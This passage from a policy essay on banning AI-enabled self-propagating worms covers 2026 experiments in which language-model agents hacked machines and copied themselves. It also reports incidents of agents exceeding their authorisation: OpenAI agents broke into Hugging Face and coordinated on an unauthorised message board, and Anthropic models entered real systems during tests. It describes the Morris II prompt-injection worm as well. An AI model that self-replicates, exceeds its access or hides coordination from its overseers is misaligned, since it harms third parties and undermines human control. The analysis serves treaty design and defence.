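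The imitation devices had an open connection that required no password, so Zhou and Freeman treat their result as an upper limit on real-world success. The devices were also too small to run GLM-5.2, which directed the copying from a separate server. This reliance on a server weakens the case that such a worm would have no central point to shut off. The researchers expect a small model to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, but The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that they call this a rough estimate and that it assumes small models keep improving at their past rate.

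Very small models still fail at much easier tasks. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) put a one-billion-parameter model on a cheap home computer and gave it a list of three devices it was allowed to control. The model then tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist. This is only an anecdote, and the models in Anthropic's tests were at least nine times larger, but many household devices have no more memory than Saxton's computer.

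### The sceptics' objections

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, responded that Anthropic had set up its experiment to succeed. The researchers' own software launched the agents, the researchers told them to spread, and the target machines had no password. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register raised similar objections. Experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* had reacted comparably to Palisade's study, seeing it more as a sign of how AI hacking tools are developing than as a case of rogue AI escaping.

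The researchers told the agents to spread. That is a good objection if the fear is that a model might escape without being told to, but it matters much less for a ban on releasing worms, because a government or criminal who released one would also tell it to spread.

The planted flaws and missing passwords are a bigger problem for the evidence. In the growth equation for a worm that picks addresses at random, the contact rate β is proportional to N, the number of vulnerable machines. If the worm could exploit only one machine in ten, it would take ten times as long to double as it would if it could exploit them all, all else being equal. Failed attempts would also slow an AI worm more than they slowed Slammer, whose probes were so small that it spread quickly even though nearly all of them were wasted. An AI model may spend a long time investigating a computer that turns out to be secure.

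The size of the models also makes it harder for agents to copy themselves. A 27-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 54 gigabytes, more than 100 million times the size of the Slammer worm. Sending it over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take 72 minutes even if nothing else used the line, and an administrator monitoring the network would have a good chance of noticing. Compression could reduce the file to about a quarter of that size, but would usually make the model somewhat worse. Guan and colleagues' worm avoided many of these transfers because it needed the model only on GPU machines, and copies elsewhere sent their prompts to those machines. However, those copies could no longer use the model if defenders cut them off from every GPU machine.

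The three 2026 experiments each left out a difficulty that another included. Guan and colleagues used varied machines and many kinds of flaw, but supplied the computing power in their main runs. Palisade's agents installed their model on the machines they captured, but those machines were few and well suited to hosting it. Anthropic used cheap hardware but made the machines easy to get into. Together, the experiments make it likely that a capable team could build an AI worm that worked in a poorly defended network. They are much weaker evidence that such a worm could spread across the Internet, where it would face all these difficulties at once.

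### What a doubling time of days means

Zhou and Freeman expect that a worm made of small models might take days to double its number of copies. They did not measure this in an outbreak, and a network of eight machines allows only three doublings. Guan and colleagues' runs neither confirm nor refute this estimate, because their worm spread at a roughly steady pace at first and then slowed as it ran out of easy targets.

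A worm that starts with one copy and doubles every T days has 2^(t/T) copies after t days, as long as it has plenty of targets left. The table shows how many days the worm would take to reach various numbers of copies.

| Infected machines | Doubling every 2 days | Every 3 days | Every 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 30 | 70 |
| 75,000 (Slammer's total) | 32 | 49 | 113 |
| 1 million | 40 | 60 | 140 |

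An AI worm that took seven weeks to infect as many machines as Slammer did would give people time to study it, publish patches, warn owners and call other governments. A hotline between Washington and Beijing could help against a worm this slow, though it would have been useless during Slammer's first ten minutes.

Defenders can use that time only if someone notices the worm. Slammer was noticeable because it flooded networks with traffic, but a slow worm on television boxes might not disturb their owners at all. If it doubled every three days and a security firm found it once it had reached 1,000 machines, it would already have been spreading for a month, and defenders would have about another month before it reached a million. If they spent three days arguing about who should act, they would have twice as many machines to clean.

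Defenders would also have to clean machines quickly. With a three-day doubling time, the number of infected machines grows by 26% a day, so defenders would need to clean about a fifth of them every day to keep the total level. A company could probably do that on its own network, but it would be much harder with off-brand household devices, whose makers may not issue updates and whose owners may not know that anything is wrong. Surviving copies could also reinfect a cleaned machine through a different weakness, so restarting it or fixing one flaw might not be enough.

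These calculations apply to small models on weak hardware. A worm that used captured data-centre GPUs might double much faster, but it would have fewer machines to install its model on, and someone is probably monitoring such expensive equipment.

### AI worms outside the laboratory

As of early December 2026, no worm with its own AI model had been publicly confirmed to have spread outside a laboratory. In the nearest case, OpenAI's agents hacked over several days into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from the evaluation group METR and from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated through an unauthorised shared message board.

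Anthropic's models also entered real systems during security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation with no Internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the test environment connected, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

These incidents show that AI agents can attack real organisations without anyone intending it, which is relevant to how a state might release a worm by accident. But a group of agents that works together to break into a company is a worm only if it also starts copies of itself on the machines it enters. The models in both cases belonged to companies that normally run them on computers they control. Stopping such agents is much easier than finding every copy of an open-weight model on other people's machines.

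The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that nobody has released an AI worm. If a worm started on one machine and the number of infected machines doubled every three days, it would be on only 128 machines after three weeks. Investigators who found one of those machines might mistake the infection for an ordinary break-in unless they also found the model.

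## Defining self-propagation in treaty language

Whether a group of hacking agents counts as a worm can depend on a single detail, such as whether it leaves working copies of itself behind. A ban would have to define such details in words that American, Chinese and Russian lawyers interpret the same way. Its drafters would have no direct model. CCDCOE's *Scenario 10*, a legal case study from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, notes that the law of war does not yet specifically prohibit any cyber capability. But drafters could borrow wording from computer-crime laws, export controls and statements about AI red lines.

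### Four elements

Software self-propagates if it meets four conditions:

1. It gains access to a computer without the consent of the owner or operator.
2. A working copy of it starts on that computer.
3. No person on the attacking side chose that computer.
4. The copy can do the same to further computers.

Consent matters because owners welcome most copying between computers. Cloud-management programs such as Kubernetes start extra copies of a website's software when traffic rises, without anyone approving each one. A ban on worms that ignored consent would cover these programs too. Criminal law already relies on consent. California's computer-crime statute covers viruses and worms that act without the owner's permission, and the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, requires its members to outlaw access "without right".

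A treaty on worms could not simply copy that phrase, because a government can give itself the right. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, under which a jury convicted Morris, exempts the lawfully authorised activities of American intelligence agencies. The consent therefore has to come from whoever owns or runs the machine, whatever the attacking state's law allows. It also has to be genuine. Customers of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, had agreed only to receive updates when attackers took over the company's update system and used it to send NotPetya to its first victims.

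The second element, a working copy, excludes an agent that breaks into a server, reads some documents and leaves. Without it, the ban would also cover much automated spying. The treaty would need to define "copy" carefully, because Conficker changed its code after release, and copies of Guan and colleagues' worm could rewrite themselves or rely on a model running on another machine. The IDAIS statement partly addresses this by counting new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities" as well as exact copies. For a worm, new software would count as a copy if it could do the same job, even if its code differed or its model ran elsewhere.

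The third element exempts manual intrusions, in which people often copy their tools from one machine to the next but choose each machine themselves. States that spy this way would be unlikely to sign a treaty without this exemption. The attacker must be the one who chooses, because if any human action were enough, a state could make its worm wait for a victim's click, as ILOVEYOU did. Halstead and Righetti count a program as a worm even if victims must open an attachment for it to spread, as long as the attacker does not have to compromise each system separately.

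The last element, repetition, makes growth exponential. A server that infects 100 machines an hour infects 2,400 in a day. A worm that starts on one machine and doubles every hour would reach more than 16 million in the same time if it did not run out of targets. If the definition left out repetition, the ban would also cover the server, which defenders can block or seize.

Drafters should not require endless repetition. eWeek's *AI Goes Rogue?* describes a test at Fudan University, called "chain of replication", in which an AI system made copies that could go on copying themselves indefinitely. A state could avoid a definition based on that test by limiting its worm to three generations. Such a worm would still reach 8,420 machines if each copy infected 20.

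Fei would add a further condition by limiting only worms that are "AI-enabled" and "adaptive". States could then keep ordinary worms, which might make them more willing to sign. But investigators would have to decide how much a worm must reason before it counts as adaptive, so the definition would again depend on measuring capability. The four elements avoid this problem because they apply equally to Slammer and to a worm that contains an AI model.

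### Whose permission, and what harm

Several statements about AI also prohibit copying without permission, but they seem to mean a different kind of permission. The World Economic Forum (2025) lists "unauthorized self-replication" and breaking into computer systems as separate examples of behaviour that AI systems must avoid. The example on the Global Call for AI Red Lines page requires "explicit human authorization". Neither specifies who must give permission. If the operator's permission is enough, an officer who releases a worm has authorised its copying, and the state could argue that it has complied with the red line.

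The IDAIS wording is stricter because it requires "explicit human approval and assistance", and nobody assists a worm with each copy. However, it limits a system's capabilities rather than regulating its release.

AI developers' safety frameworks also focus on ability. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), the paper on Palisade's tests, notes that past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks listed autonomous replication as a capability that required safeguards. The paper distinguishes people who deliberately release AI worms from AI agents that copy themselves on their own initiative. The difference is whether the operator permitted the copying, so the operator's permission is a sensible test for escaped AI. A ban on worms has to cover deliberate releases as well, so its test has to be whether the owner of the machine receiving the copy gave permission.

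Legal definitions of cyber weapons mostly depend on harm. CCDCOE quotes the definition in the Tallinn Manual, an influential guide by legal experts, which covers cyber tools meant to injure people or damage objects. A US Air Force instruction has a broader definition that includes programs intended to disrupt or manipulate an adversary's systems. Neither definition mentions copying, but a 1994 Chinese regulation defines a computer virus as code that damages functions or data, impairs the computer's use and can copy itself.

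An agent that copies itself but has no harmful payload would fall outside the Tallinn definition and perhaps the Chinese one. The models that hacked for resources in Xudong Pan's tests may be an example. Such an agent fits all four elements, and there are good reasons to include it in a ban. The Slammer worm did harm without a payload, and an operator can later send a payload to machines that already have a copy of the agent.

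### Updates, security tests and research

A poor definition can harm useful work. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls, agreed to restrict exports of tools for making and delivering "intrusion software". They defined this roughly as software that evades a computer's defences and then extracts data or runs outside instructions. When the United States published a draft rule in 2015, security companies objected that they might need export licences for ordinary testing tools, or to tell a foreign colleague about a flaw. In 2017 the members exempted the disclosure of flaws, the response to attacks, and updates that the owner or administrator of the receiving system has authorised.

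Wassenaar's first definition caused trouble partly because it described techniques that both attackers and defenders use. The four elements are narrower. They allow automatic updates, even those that computers pass to one another, because the owner has agreed to them. They also allow an AI agent that tests a company's security to spread through the company's whole network if the company has consented. The Budapest Convention has a similar exception for authorised testing of computer systems.

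Consent from one owner does not cover another owner's machines. If a testing agent strayed into an outside organisation's systems, as Anthropic's models did in 2026, and left copies that could spread further, it would meet the definition even if its operators meant no harm.

Laboratory research on isolated machines needs no special permission if the researchers own all the machines. The isolation matters most, because any government could describe a release as research. UN News' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face break-in, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI blamed the combination of a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. Worm researchers create the capability on purpose, so they depend on controlling the environment.

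Welchia meets all four conditions, but it is a harder case because the worm repaired computers. It appeared in August 2003 and entered Windows machines through the same flaw as Blaster, a worm that was then spreading widely. It deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the machine, all without the owners' permission. Its traffic clogged the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network and disrupted check-in at Air Canada.

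Some governments might want an exemption for repair worms, and the case for one would be stronger during an outbreak on household devices that their owners never update. But a general exemption for good intentions would be easy to abuse, since any state could add a patch to its worm and call it a repair tool. Requiring the other parties to agree before each release would be safer, though perhaps too slow.

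### Attacks near the edge of the definition

Mirai, a botnet that infected hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and similar devices in 2016, spread in two steps. Each infected device searched the Internet for others with default passwords. When it guessed a password, it reported the new device's address to a server, and the operators' software then logged in and installed Mirai. No device installed Mirai on another by itself, so Mirai's makers could have denied that the program "copies itself".

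Mirai relied on a server to infect each device, but it still spread like a worm because every infected device searched for more targets. In a 2017 reconstruction of the outbreak, Manos Antonakakis and colleagues found that it infected about 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours. The definition should therefore include software that finds or attacks the next machine, even if a server completes the infection.

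This broader wording could accidentally cover attacks in which one central model directs many intrusions. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, with Claude doing most of the work. Claude ran on Anthropic's servers and did not copy itself to the victims' machines. A ban on self-propagation would allow such an operation, and a state with a large data centre could attack thousands of organisations at once. But the number of simultaneous attacks would depend on the state's own computing power and would not grow with the number of victims.

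An attacker directing intrusions from a central server may leave a small program on one machine to relay commands to the next. If relaying commands counted as helping to infect the next machine, the ban would cover much autonomous spying. A workable test is whether the software on the victim's machine looks for or attacks other machines by itself, as Mirai's did, or only passes on commands. Programmers can blur this distinction by moving the searching and attacking from the victim's machine to the server.

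Other attacks spread without installing a program on a computer. In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated Morris II, a message containing hidden instructions for AI e-mail assistants. An assistant that processed the message could leak private data and copy the instructions into its outgoing mail, where other people's assistants would follow them. Morris II copies only text, and Calif's WeChat worm hijacks accounts. A definition limited to computers might miss both, so it should also mention accounts and AI assistants. An ordinary chain letter would remain legal because it does not gain access to anything.

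Militaries would probably want an exemption for worms that stay inside one target's network. Such a worm meets the four conditions, but its makers could fairly call it a targeted weapon. The exemption would depend on the attacker knowing where the target's network ends, and the makers of the next NotPetya could claim they had expected it to stay inside that network. A ban without the exemption is clearer, but states would give up more by signing it.

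Human approval is also a matter of degree. An officer might approve a list of 10,000 addresses without looking closely at any of them, but if the software keeps to the list, it will stop at 10,000. An officer who approves "every mail server in the country" sets no such limit, because nobody knows how many there are or which other networks they connect to. For a ban on spreading, it matters more that someone fixed the list before the attack than how long they spent on each address.

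### Three ways to word the ban

Drafters could base the ban on a mechanism, on an effect or on human control:

- **Mechanism:** no state may release software that meets the four conditions.
- **Effect:** no state may release software that spreads beyond a target the state named beforehand.
- **Human control:** no state may carry out a cyberattack unless a person has approved each target.

All three would permit normal updates, authorised security tests and research on isolated machines. The table compares them on the harder cases.

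| Case | Mechanism | Effect | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm that stays in one target's network | Banned | Allowed | Banned |
| Mirai | Banned if servers may finish the job | Banned | Banned |
| Welchia | Banned | Banned | Unclear whether repair is an attack |
| Messages that AI assistants forward | Banned if assistants count | Banned | Banned |
| Central model directing many intrusions | Allowed | Allowed if it keeps to named targets | Banned unless a person approves each |
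| Self-copying agent with no payload | Banned | Banned if it leaves the target | Unclear whether copying is an attack |
| Bulk approval of a closed list | Allowed | Allowed if it keeps to the list | Depends on what counts as approval |

A definition based on effect comes closest to what people fear about worms, and it would let states keep any worm they could control. But a state would never announce its target in advance. It would name the target only in a secret order, and that name could be as broad as "Ukraine". The state also could not be sure it was complying until the worm had stopped.

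Drafters would also have to decide which effect counts as a violation. CCDCOE's hypothetical malware spreads through civilian networks, briefly slows each computer, and then shuts itself down unless it finds a particular controller that maintains military equipment. It would violate a rule against spreading beyond the target, but probably not a rule against damaging anything else.

Human control has the most support in talks between American and Chinese experts. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans be able to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wanted the two countries to define "meaningful human control" together. Otherwise, each could use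 the phrase to justify a different level of autonomy.

Sisson's rule addresses the danger of a machine starting a conflict by itself, which is a different problem from worms. A person who deliberately releases a worm has initiated the attack, so the rule would permit the release unless every infection counted as a new attack. Counting every infection this way would also restrict central models that direct many intrusions without copying themselves, a restriction states might find much harder to accept.

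The mechanism-based wording seems the best of the three for a ban on worms. A government lawyer can apply most of it to a program before release, and it does not require guessing how far the program will spread.

### An illustrative clause and a way around it

No government has proposed the following text, which only illustrates how a clause based on the mechanism might look.

> *Illustrative clause*
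>
> 1. No Party shall release self-propagating software or help others do so.
> 2. Software is self-propagating if, after entering a computer, account or AI assistant without its owner's or operator's consent, it can find or attack others so that a working version starts there, directly or with the help of another computer, unless a person acting for the Party chose each of them beforehand.
> 3. A working version is any software or text that can do the same again, even if its code differs or part of it runs elsewhere.
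> 4. Neither deception nor the law of the releasing Party can take the place of consent.
> 5. Running such software only on isolated computers, with their owners' consent, is not release.

A state could get around paragraph 2 by adding an approval server. Each infected machine would send the server a list of machines it could attack next. An officer would approve the lists, and the server would send back permission to proceed. On paper, a person would have chosen every target. If the lists totaled 5,000 machines an hour, the officer would have 0.72 seconds for each, and might approve them all with one keystroke. The state could also replace the officer with a script whenever it wanted the worm to spread faster.

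A security firm that captured a copy of the agent could see that it searched for other machines, attacked them and waited for a signal, but not whether a person or a script had sent the signal. Of the four elements, only the human decision happens away from the victims' machines. The evidence of that decision would be in a government building, and supporters of a ban see the same difficulty in capability limits.

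Drafters could respond by shifting the burden of proof. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model treaty against artificial superintelligence from If Anyone Builds It, presumes that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and beyond the treaty's limits is trying to build a superintelligence. It also forbids states to split up groups of AI chips to stay below a threshold. A treaty on worms could likewise treat several programs that work together as one, and presume that software self-propagates if it attacks further machines from those it has entered. The accused state would then have to prove that a person chose each target.

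To do that, the state would have to hand over records of a secret operation, including a list of the places it had broken into. Few governments would agree to this, and a state could forge the records anyway. The alternative is to drop the requirement about human choice and ban all software that attacks other machines from a victim's computer. Investigators would need only a captured copy of the software to apply that rule, but states would also have to give up some of the automated tools their own hackers use for lateral movement.

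## The law of war and earlier norm proposals on indiscriminate malware

The law of war forbids indiscriminate weapons, and people often describe worms as indiscriminate. But the prohibition depends on harm to civilians, not on whether software copies itself, so it does not already ban every worm. It also applies only in armed conflict, while most cyber operations happen in peacetime. Since 2014, companies, experts and diplomats have proposed several peacetime norms, but none of them forbids a state to release software just because it spreads.

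### Indiscriminate by nature or by use

The central text is Additional Protocol I, a treaty of 1977 that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks and describes three kinds:

- The attacker does not direct the attack at a specific military objective.
- The attacker uses a weapon or method that nobody could direct at a specific military objective.
- The attacker uses a weapon or method whose effects nobody could limit as the law requires.

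In each case, the attack must also be of a kind that strikes military targets and civilians without distinction.

A soldier who fires an accurate rifle at random into a crowded town makes an indiscriminate attack with a lawful weapon. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if even a careful user could not aim it or limit its effects. Boothby (2013), in *Methods and Means of Cyber Warfare*, gives the example of Germany's V-2 rockets in the Second World War. *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks*, part of a study of customary law by the International Committee of the Red Cross, mentions biological weapons, whose effects escape the attacker's control after release.

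A state may keep a lawful weapon and judge each attack separately, but it may never use a weapon that is indiscriminate by nature. If worms belonged in that category, the law of war would already ban their use in war.

States adopted this definition by 77 votes to one, with 16 abstentions. France voted against Article 51 because it thought the paragraph's complexity would hamper a country defending itself against invasion, but it entered no reservation to the article when it later joined the treaty. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but the ICRC considers the definition customary law, which would bind the United States as well.

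Rule 105 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0, the 2017 edition of the experts' guide, applies the two tests for weapons to cyber operations. Malware is indiscriminate by nature if an attacker cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law of armed conflict requires. The manual does not bind states, but military lawyers use it widely.

The experts' commentary narrows the rule. Effects that are only inconvenient or annoying do not count, however far they spread. Malware also complies if its user could limit its effects in some circumstances. For example, a program that cannot tell one computer from another might still be lawful if an attacker could release it inside a closed military network. The experts had trouble thinking of any cyber weapon that would break the rule.

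Boothby is more willing to see worms as a possible example, but only those "whose nature is to spread their effects uncontrollably". On this view too, a worm's lawfulness depends on where it does damage. A worm could reach a million computers and still be lawful if it had no significant effect on most of them.

### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

Article 36 of the same protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers disagree about whether this duty binds states outside the treaty. The United States and Israel are not parties but carry out such reviews.

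The first question in reviewing a worm is whether it is a weapon. Under the Tallinn Manual's definition, a cyber weapon must be capable of injuring people or damaging objects. Tsagourias and Biggio (2022), in *The Regulation of Cyber Weapons*, point out that this definition excludes Shamoon, malware that deleted data from more than 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco. They would extend the definition to tools that incapacitate people or objects. Under the narrower definition, a state would not have to review a worm that only erased data, however widely it spread.

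The reviewers would next look for a treaty that specifically bans the weapon. No such treaty exists for cyber weapons, so they have to fall back on general tests, such as whether the worm is indiscriminate. A treaty banning worms would let a military lawyer reject a self-propagating program based on what it does, without having to forecast the damage.

Forecasting how malware will behave is the weakest part of the present system of weapons reviews. Tsagourias and Biggio note that malware can take paths nobody foresaw, that reviewers may know little about the target's connections to other networks, and that simulations do not reproduce the conditions of a real release. Programmers also keep modifying malware as defenders install patches, but Tsagourias and Biggio would require a new review only when a change significantly alters what the weapon does. They conclude that reviews are a weak form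 of regulation, partly because many states do not conduct them and those that do seldom publish the results.

An AI worm would make the problem of modification worse. If a military worm rewrote its own code after release, as Guan and colleagues' worm sometimes did in the laboratory, the running program might no longer be the one lawyers had approved, and nobody could stop it for a second review.

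### Testing a worm that damages one kind of controller

CCDCOE's Scenario 10 illustrates the tests with self-copying malware belonging to State A. The malware briefly slows each civilian computer it enters while searching for a type of controller that several states use to automate the maintenance of military equipment. When it finds one, it alters the maintenance process so that the machines wreck the equipment they are supposed to service.

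The program is a weapon because it can destroy equipment. It also passes the test of direction, since State A designed it to damage controllers that serve a military purpose. Whether its effects are limited is harder to decide, because State A does not control where the copies go and expects them to interfere with civilian computers on the way.

CCDCOE concludes that the malware would probably still be lawful, because a temporary slowdown is an inconvenience, which does not legally count as damage to civilians. An effective kill switch would strengthen State A's case by letting it limit the malware's effects. State A would still have to consider each attack separately, because a lawful weapon can be used unlawfully.

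Two of the scenario's assumptions make this conclusion seem more certain than it is. One is that the slowdown will be as mild on the Internet as it was in State A's controlled tests. All of Slammer's harm came from the combined traffic of its copies. A test on a few machines may measure a copy's effect on its host but miss the effect of a hundred thousand copies on the network.

The other assumption is that damaging the controller always means damaging the enemy. Several states use the controller, and some of them may be neutral or even State A's allies. The malware identifies the controller but not its owner, so unless State A adds a check for the owner, it could sabotage the forces of a country that has no part in the war.

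CCDCOE's *Scenario 28* deals with a worm whose restrictions may fail. State A wants to use the worm to destroy consoles in an enemy's military command system. It has designed the worm to stay inactive elsewhere, but sees a moderate likelihood that the worm will escape and ruin one civilian console in the enemy country and many more in neutral State C.

The law of war has a separate rule for this situation, proportionality, which makes an attack on a military target unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Lawyers disagree about whether harm in a neutral country counts. The view that it does appears to have more support, but even on that view CCDCOE thinks the attack may be lawful, because destroying the command system would be such a large advantage.

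State A would probably still break the law of neutrality, which protects countries not taking part in a war, because it foresaw more than trivial harm in State C and released the worm anyway. So in this example, the rule most likely to prohibit the worm does not depend on whether it is an indiscriminate weapon. A state planning to release a worm would need to consider neutral countries in particular, since worms have a long record of crossing borders.

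### Why spreading is a separate property

Spreading is neither necessary nor sufficient for malware to be indiscriminate. The table applies the wartime test to some examples, assuming that destroying data counts as damage.

| Example | Spreads by itself? | Indiscriminate? |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | Yes | Yes |
| Stuxnet | Yes | Probably not, because it damaged only selected equipment |
| Slammer | Yes | Arguable, because it had no payload but its traffic did harm |
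| One server erasing every computer that has a certain flaw | No | Yes |
| Manual intrusion into one army's network | No | No |

A ban on releasing worms would therefore be stricter than the law of war in forbidding Stuxnet, which the law would probably have allowed in wartime, and looser in doing nothing about the server. Because the ban would do more than apply an old principle to new technology, its supporters have to argue that states should give up even well-targeted worms, either because attackers too often misjudge their targeting or because a rule with no exceptions is easier to apply.

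The case for calling a worm indiscriminate by nature is stronger if the worm contains an AI model. Reviewers of the malware in Scenario 10 could read its code and find the exact condition that sets off the payload. If a model decides what to do on each machine, reviewers can only test how it behaves in a sample of situations. The worm's designers could put the payload behind a fixed check that the model does not control, but a worm that can rewrite its own code might remove the check.

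Even so, a state could answer that its AI worm is meant for a closed military network, where it could do little harm to civilians however it behaved. Under the Tallinn Manual's reading, that might be enough to make the weapon itself lawful, but not its release on the open Internet. The general law would therefore probably never prohibit AI worms outright, and states would have to write a ban themselves.

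### Why the law seldom applies

All of these rules belong to international humanitarian law, the formal name for the law of war. In 2021 a group of government experts at the United Nations noted that this law applies only in armed conflict, and the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) repeated the point. WannaCry was among the least selective pieces of malware, but the prohibition on indiscriminate attacks did not apply to it because North Korea was not at war with the countries whose hospitals and universities it disrupted.

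Even during a war, the prohibition covers only operations that count as attacks. CCDCOE reports that Denmark, Israel and Peru require physical damage. Bolivia, Ecuador, France, Germany, Guatemala, Japan, New Zealand and the ICRC think disabling a system can be enough. France takes the broadest view, counting even a temporary and reversible loss of service. A worm that locked a hospital's computers for a day could therefore be an attack under France's interpretation but not Israel's.

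NotPetya falls between these categories. Russia and Ukraine were already in an armed conflict in 2017, so the law of war could have applied to an operation connected with it. But most of the damage was in other countries, and it consisted of lost data and money. The shipping company Maersk alone reported losing 49,000 laptops and 3,500 servers. Kaminska and colleagues treat the operation as below the threshold of a use of force, because it injured nobody and caused no significant damage beyond the lost data and money.

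Governments condemned NotPetya without saying which law it had broken. In February 2018 Britain criticised its "indiscriminate design", and the White House called it reckless and indiscriminate and promised international consequences. Tom Bossert, then President Trump's homeland security adviser, went further, telling a journalist that in the American view "any malware that propagates recklessly, without bounds" violated every standard of proportionality and discrimination.

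Bossert's remark is probably the closest a senior American official had come to condemning a worm for how it spread. It used terms from the law of war but was not a legal finding. According to Kaminska and colleagues, by 2021 no state had formally said that NotPetya violated any principle of international law.

The biggest worm attack by a state produced very little law, and the governments did not explain this silence. One likely reason is that a state that declares an operation unlawful sets a standard for its own hackers. Experts widely attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, and the word "recklessly" in Bossert's remark leaves room for a worm like that.

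### Microsoft and the United Nations experts

Microsoft began proposing peacetime rules before either of the 2017 worms. In December 2014 it published six norms for governments. Under these norms, governments would report software flaws to the makers instead of hoarding them, help stop cyber weapons from proliferating, and avoid offensive operations that could cause mass disruption. Any cyber weapons they developed should be "limited, precise, and not reusable".

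In February 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a Digital Geneva Convention that would make similar commitments binding and protect technology companies and critical infrastructure from state attacks. WannaCry appeared three months later, using an exploit that an American agency had kept secret and then lost. The attack illustrated Microsoft's argument well, but governments did not take up the convention.

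Microsoft's proposals would have covered NotPetya, which was neither limited nor precise, but they did not cover spreading as such. A worm with a selective payload could meet the first two conditions and would be most likely to fail the third, because others can study every copy it leaves behind. Tsagourias and Biggio note that part of Stuxnet's source code was freely available online after its discovery.

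The norms with the most official support date from 2015, when a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven, all voluntary. Under the one most relevant to worms, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that violates its obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs its service to the public. Under others, states should seek to prevent the proliferation of malicious tools and, as a form of due diligence, should not knowingly allow internationally wrongful cyber acts from their territory.

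The norm on critical infrastructure applies in peacetime and does not require physical destruction, so it avoids two of the gaps in the law of war, but it has others. A state whose worm accidentally shut down a foreign hospital could say it had not intended any damage there. It could also deny that it had broken any obligation under international law, and after NotPetya no government was willing to name one that the attack had broken. The norm also does not cover a worm that spreads only through shops, offices and homes.

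### The Paris Call and the Global Commission

In November 2018, France launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a declaration for governments, companies and other organisations to sign. It condemns malicious cyber activities in peacetime, including those that threaten or cause "significant, indiscriminate or systemic harm" to people and critical infrastructure. The phrase fits NotPetya well and applies regardless of the attacker's intent.

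However, the declaration is about harm, and it makes only general commitments to cooperate and improve protection. A state could release a harmless worm without contradicting it, and even releasing a harmful one would break no specific promise about how to build or use malware.

The final report of the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an independent group of former officials and other experts, included a norm that more closely addresses how a worm works. Under it, published in November 2019, neither states nor anyone else should "commandeer the general public's ICT resources for use as botnets or for similar purposes". ICT (information and communications technology) resources include people's computers, phones and household devices.

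Kaminska and colleagues think the words "similar purposes" might extend this norm to attacks like NotPetya. That reading is possible because each infected computer helped to infect others, but NotPetya's main purpose was to destroy machines, not to use them. The norm fits an AI worm better, because a worm that runs its model on captured graphics processors, or on television boxes in people's homes, is clearly commandeering the public's equipment, even if its payload never harms anyone.

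Of the proposals that predate AI worms, this norm comes closest to covering spreading itself, but it has a large gap. It would not cover a worm that used only military or government computers, because such a worm would not be taking over the general public's resources. The norm would also cover Mirai or a botnet built with malicious emails, because it concerns how attackers use a machine, not how they got into it.

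### Careful hacking and careful design

Two proposals in 2021 accepted that states would keep hacking each other and tried to make them do it more carefully. In August, Perri Adams, Dave Aitel, George Perkovich and JD Work published an essay in Lawfare on responsible cyber offense. They compared two recent spying campaigns. Russian hackers had put a backdoor into an update for SolarWinds' network software. Thousands of organisations installed the update, but the hackers exploited only a small share of them. Chinese hackers had broken into tens of thousands of Microsoft Exchange e-mail servers and left backdoors that criminals could find and use.

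The essay judged the Chinese campaign much less responsible, even though both were espionage. It called on states to test their tools, avoid indiscriminate targeting, keep automated operations under control, and prevent criminals from taking over the access they created. A worm is an extreme case of automation, so this advice would count against most worms, though it would not rule out one that its makers had tested and tightly limited.

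The comparison also shows a limit of any ban on self-propagation. The hackers put thousands of bystanders at risk by installing backdoors on Exchange servers, but they could do this remotely, without a program that copied itself. To prevent such recklessness, governments would also need rules on targeting and on cleaning up afterward.

Kaminska and colleagues had proposed a more exact norm a few months earlier, under which states should "design cyber operations so as to prevent them from indiscriminately inflicting damage". This non-binding norm would apply below the threshold of a use of force and cover the destruction of data. Before launching an operation, a state would review the design to make sure the malware could recognise its target.

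Kaminska and colleagues begin with the distinction between a weapon's nature and its use. Lawyers can separate the two for a rifle because the soldier chooses where to point it. Automated malware moves on its own after release, following instructions that its programmers wrote earlier. They argue that the design of such a weapon determines its use, so it makes no sense to approve the design and consider the use later.

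The main sign of a violation is malware that spreads and cannot distinguish its target from other systems before delivering its payload. A state breaks the norm whatever its intention, even if programmers made the malware indiscriminate through negligence or a coding error. This is an advantage over the 2015 norm on critical infrastructure, because nobody has to prove what the planners intended.

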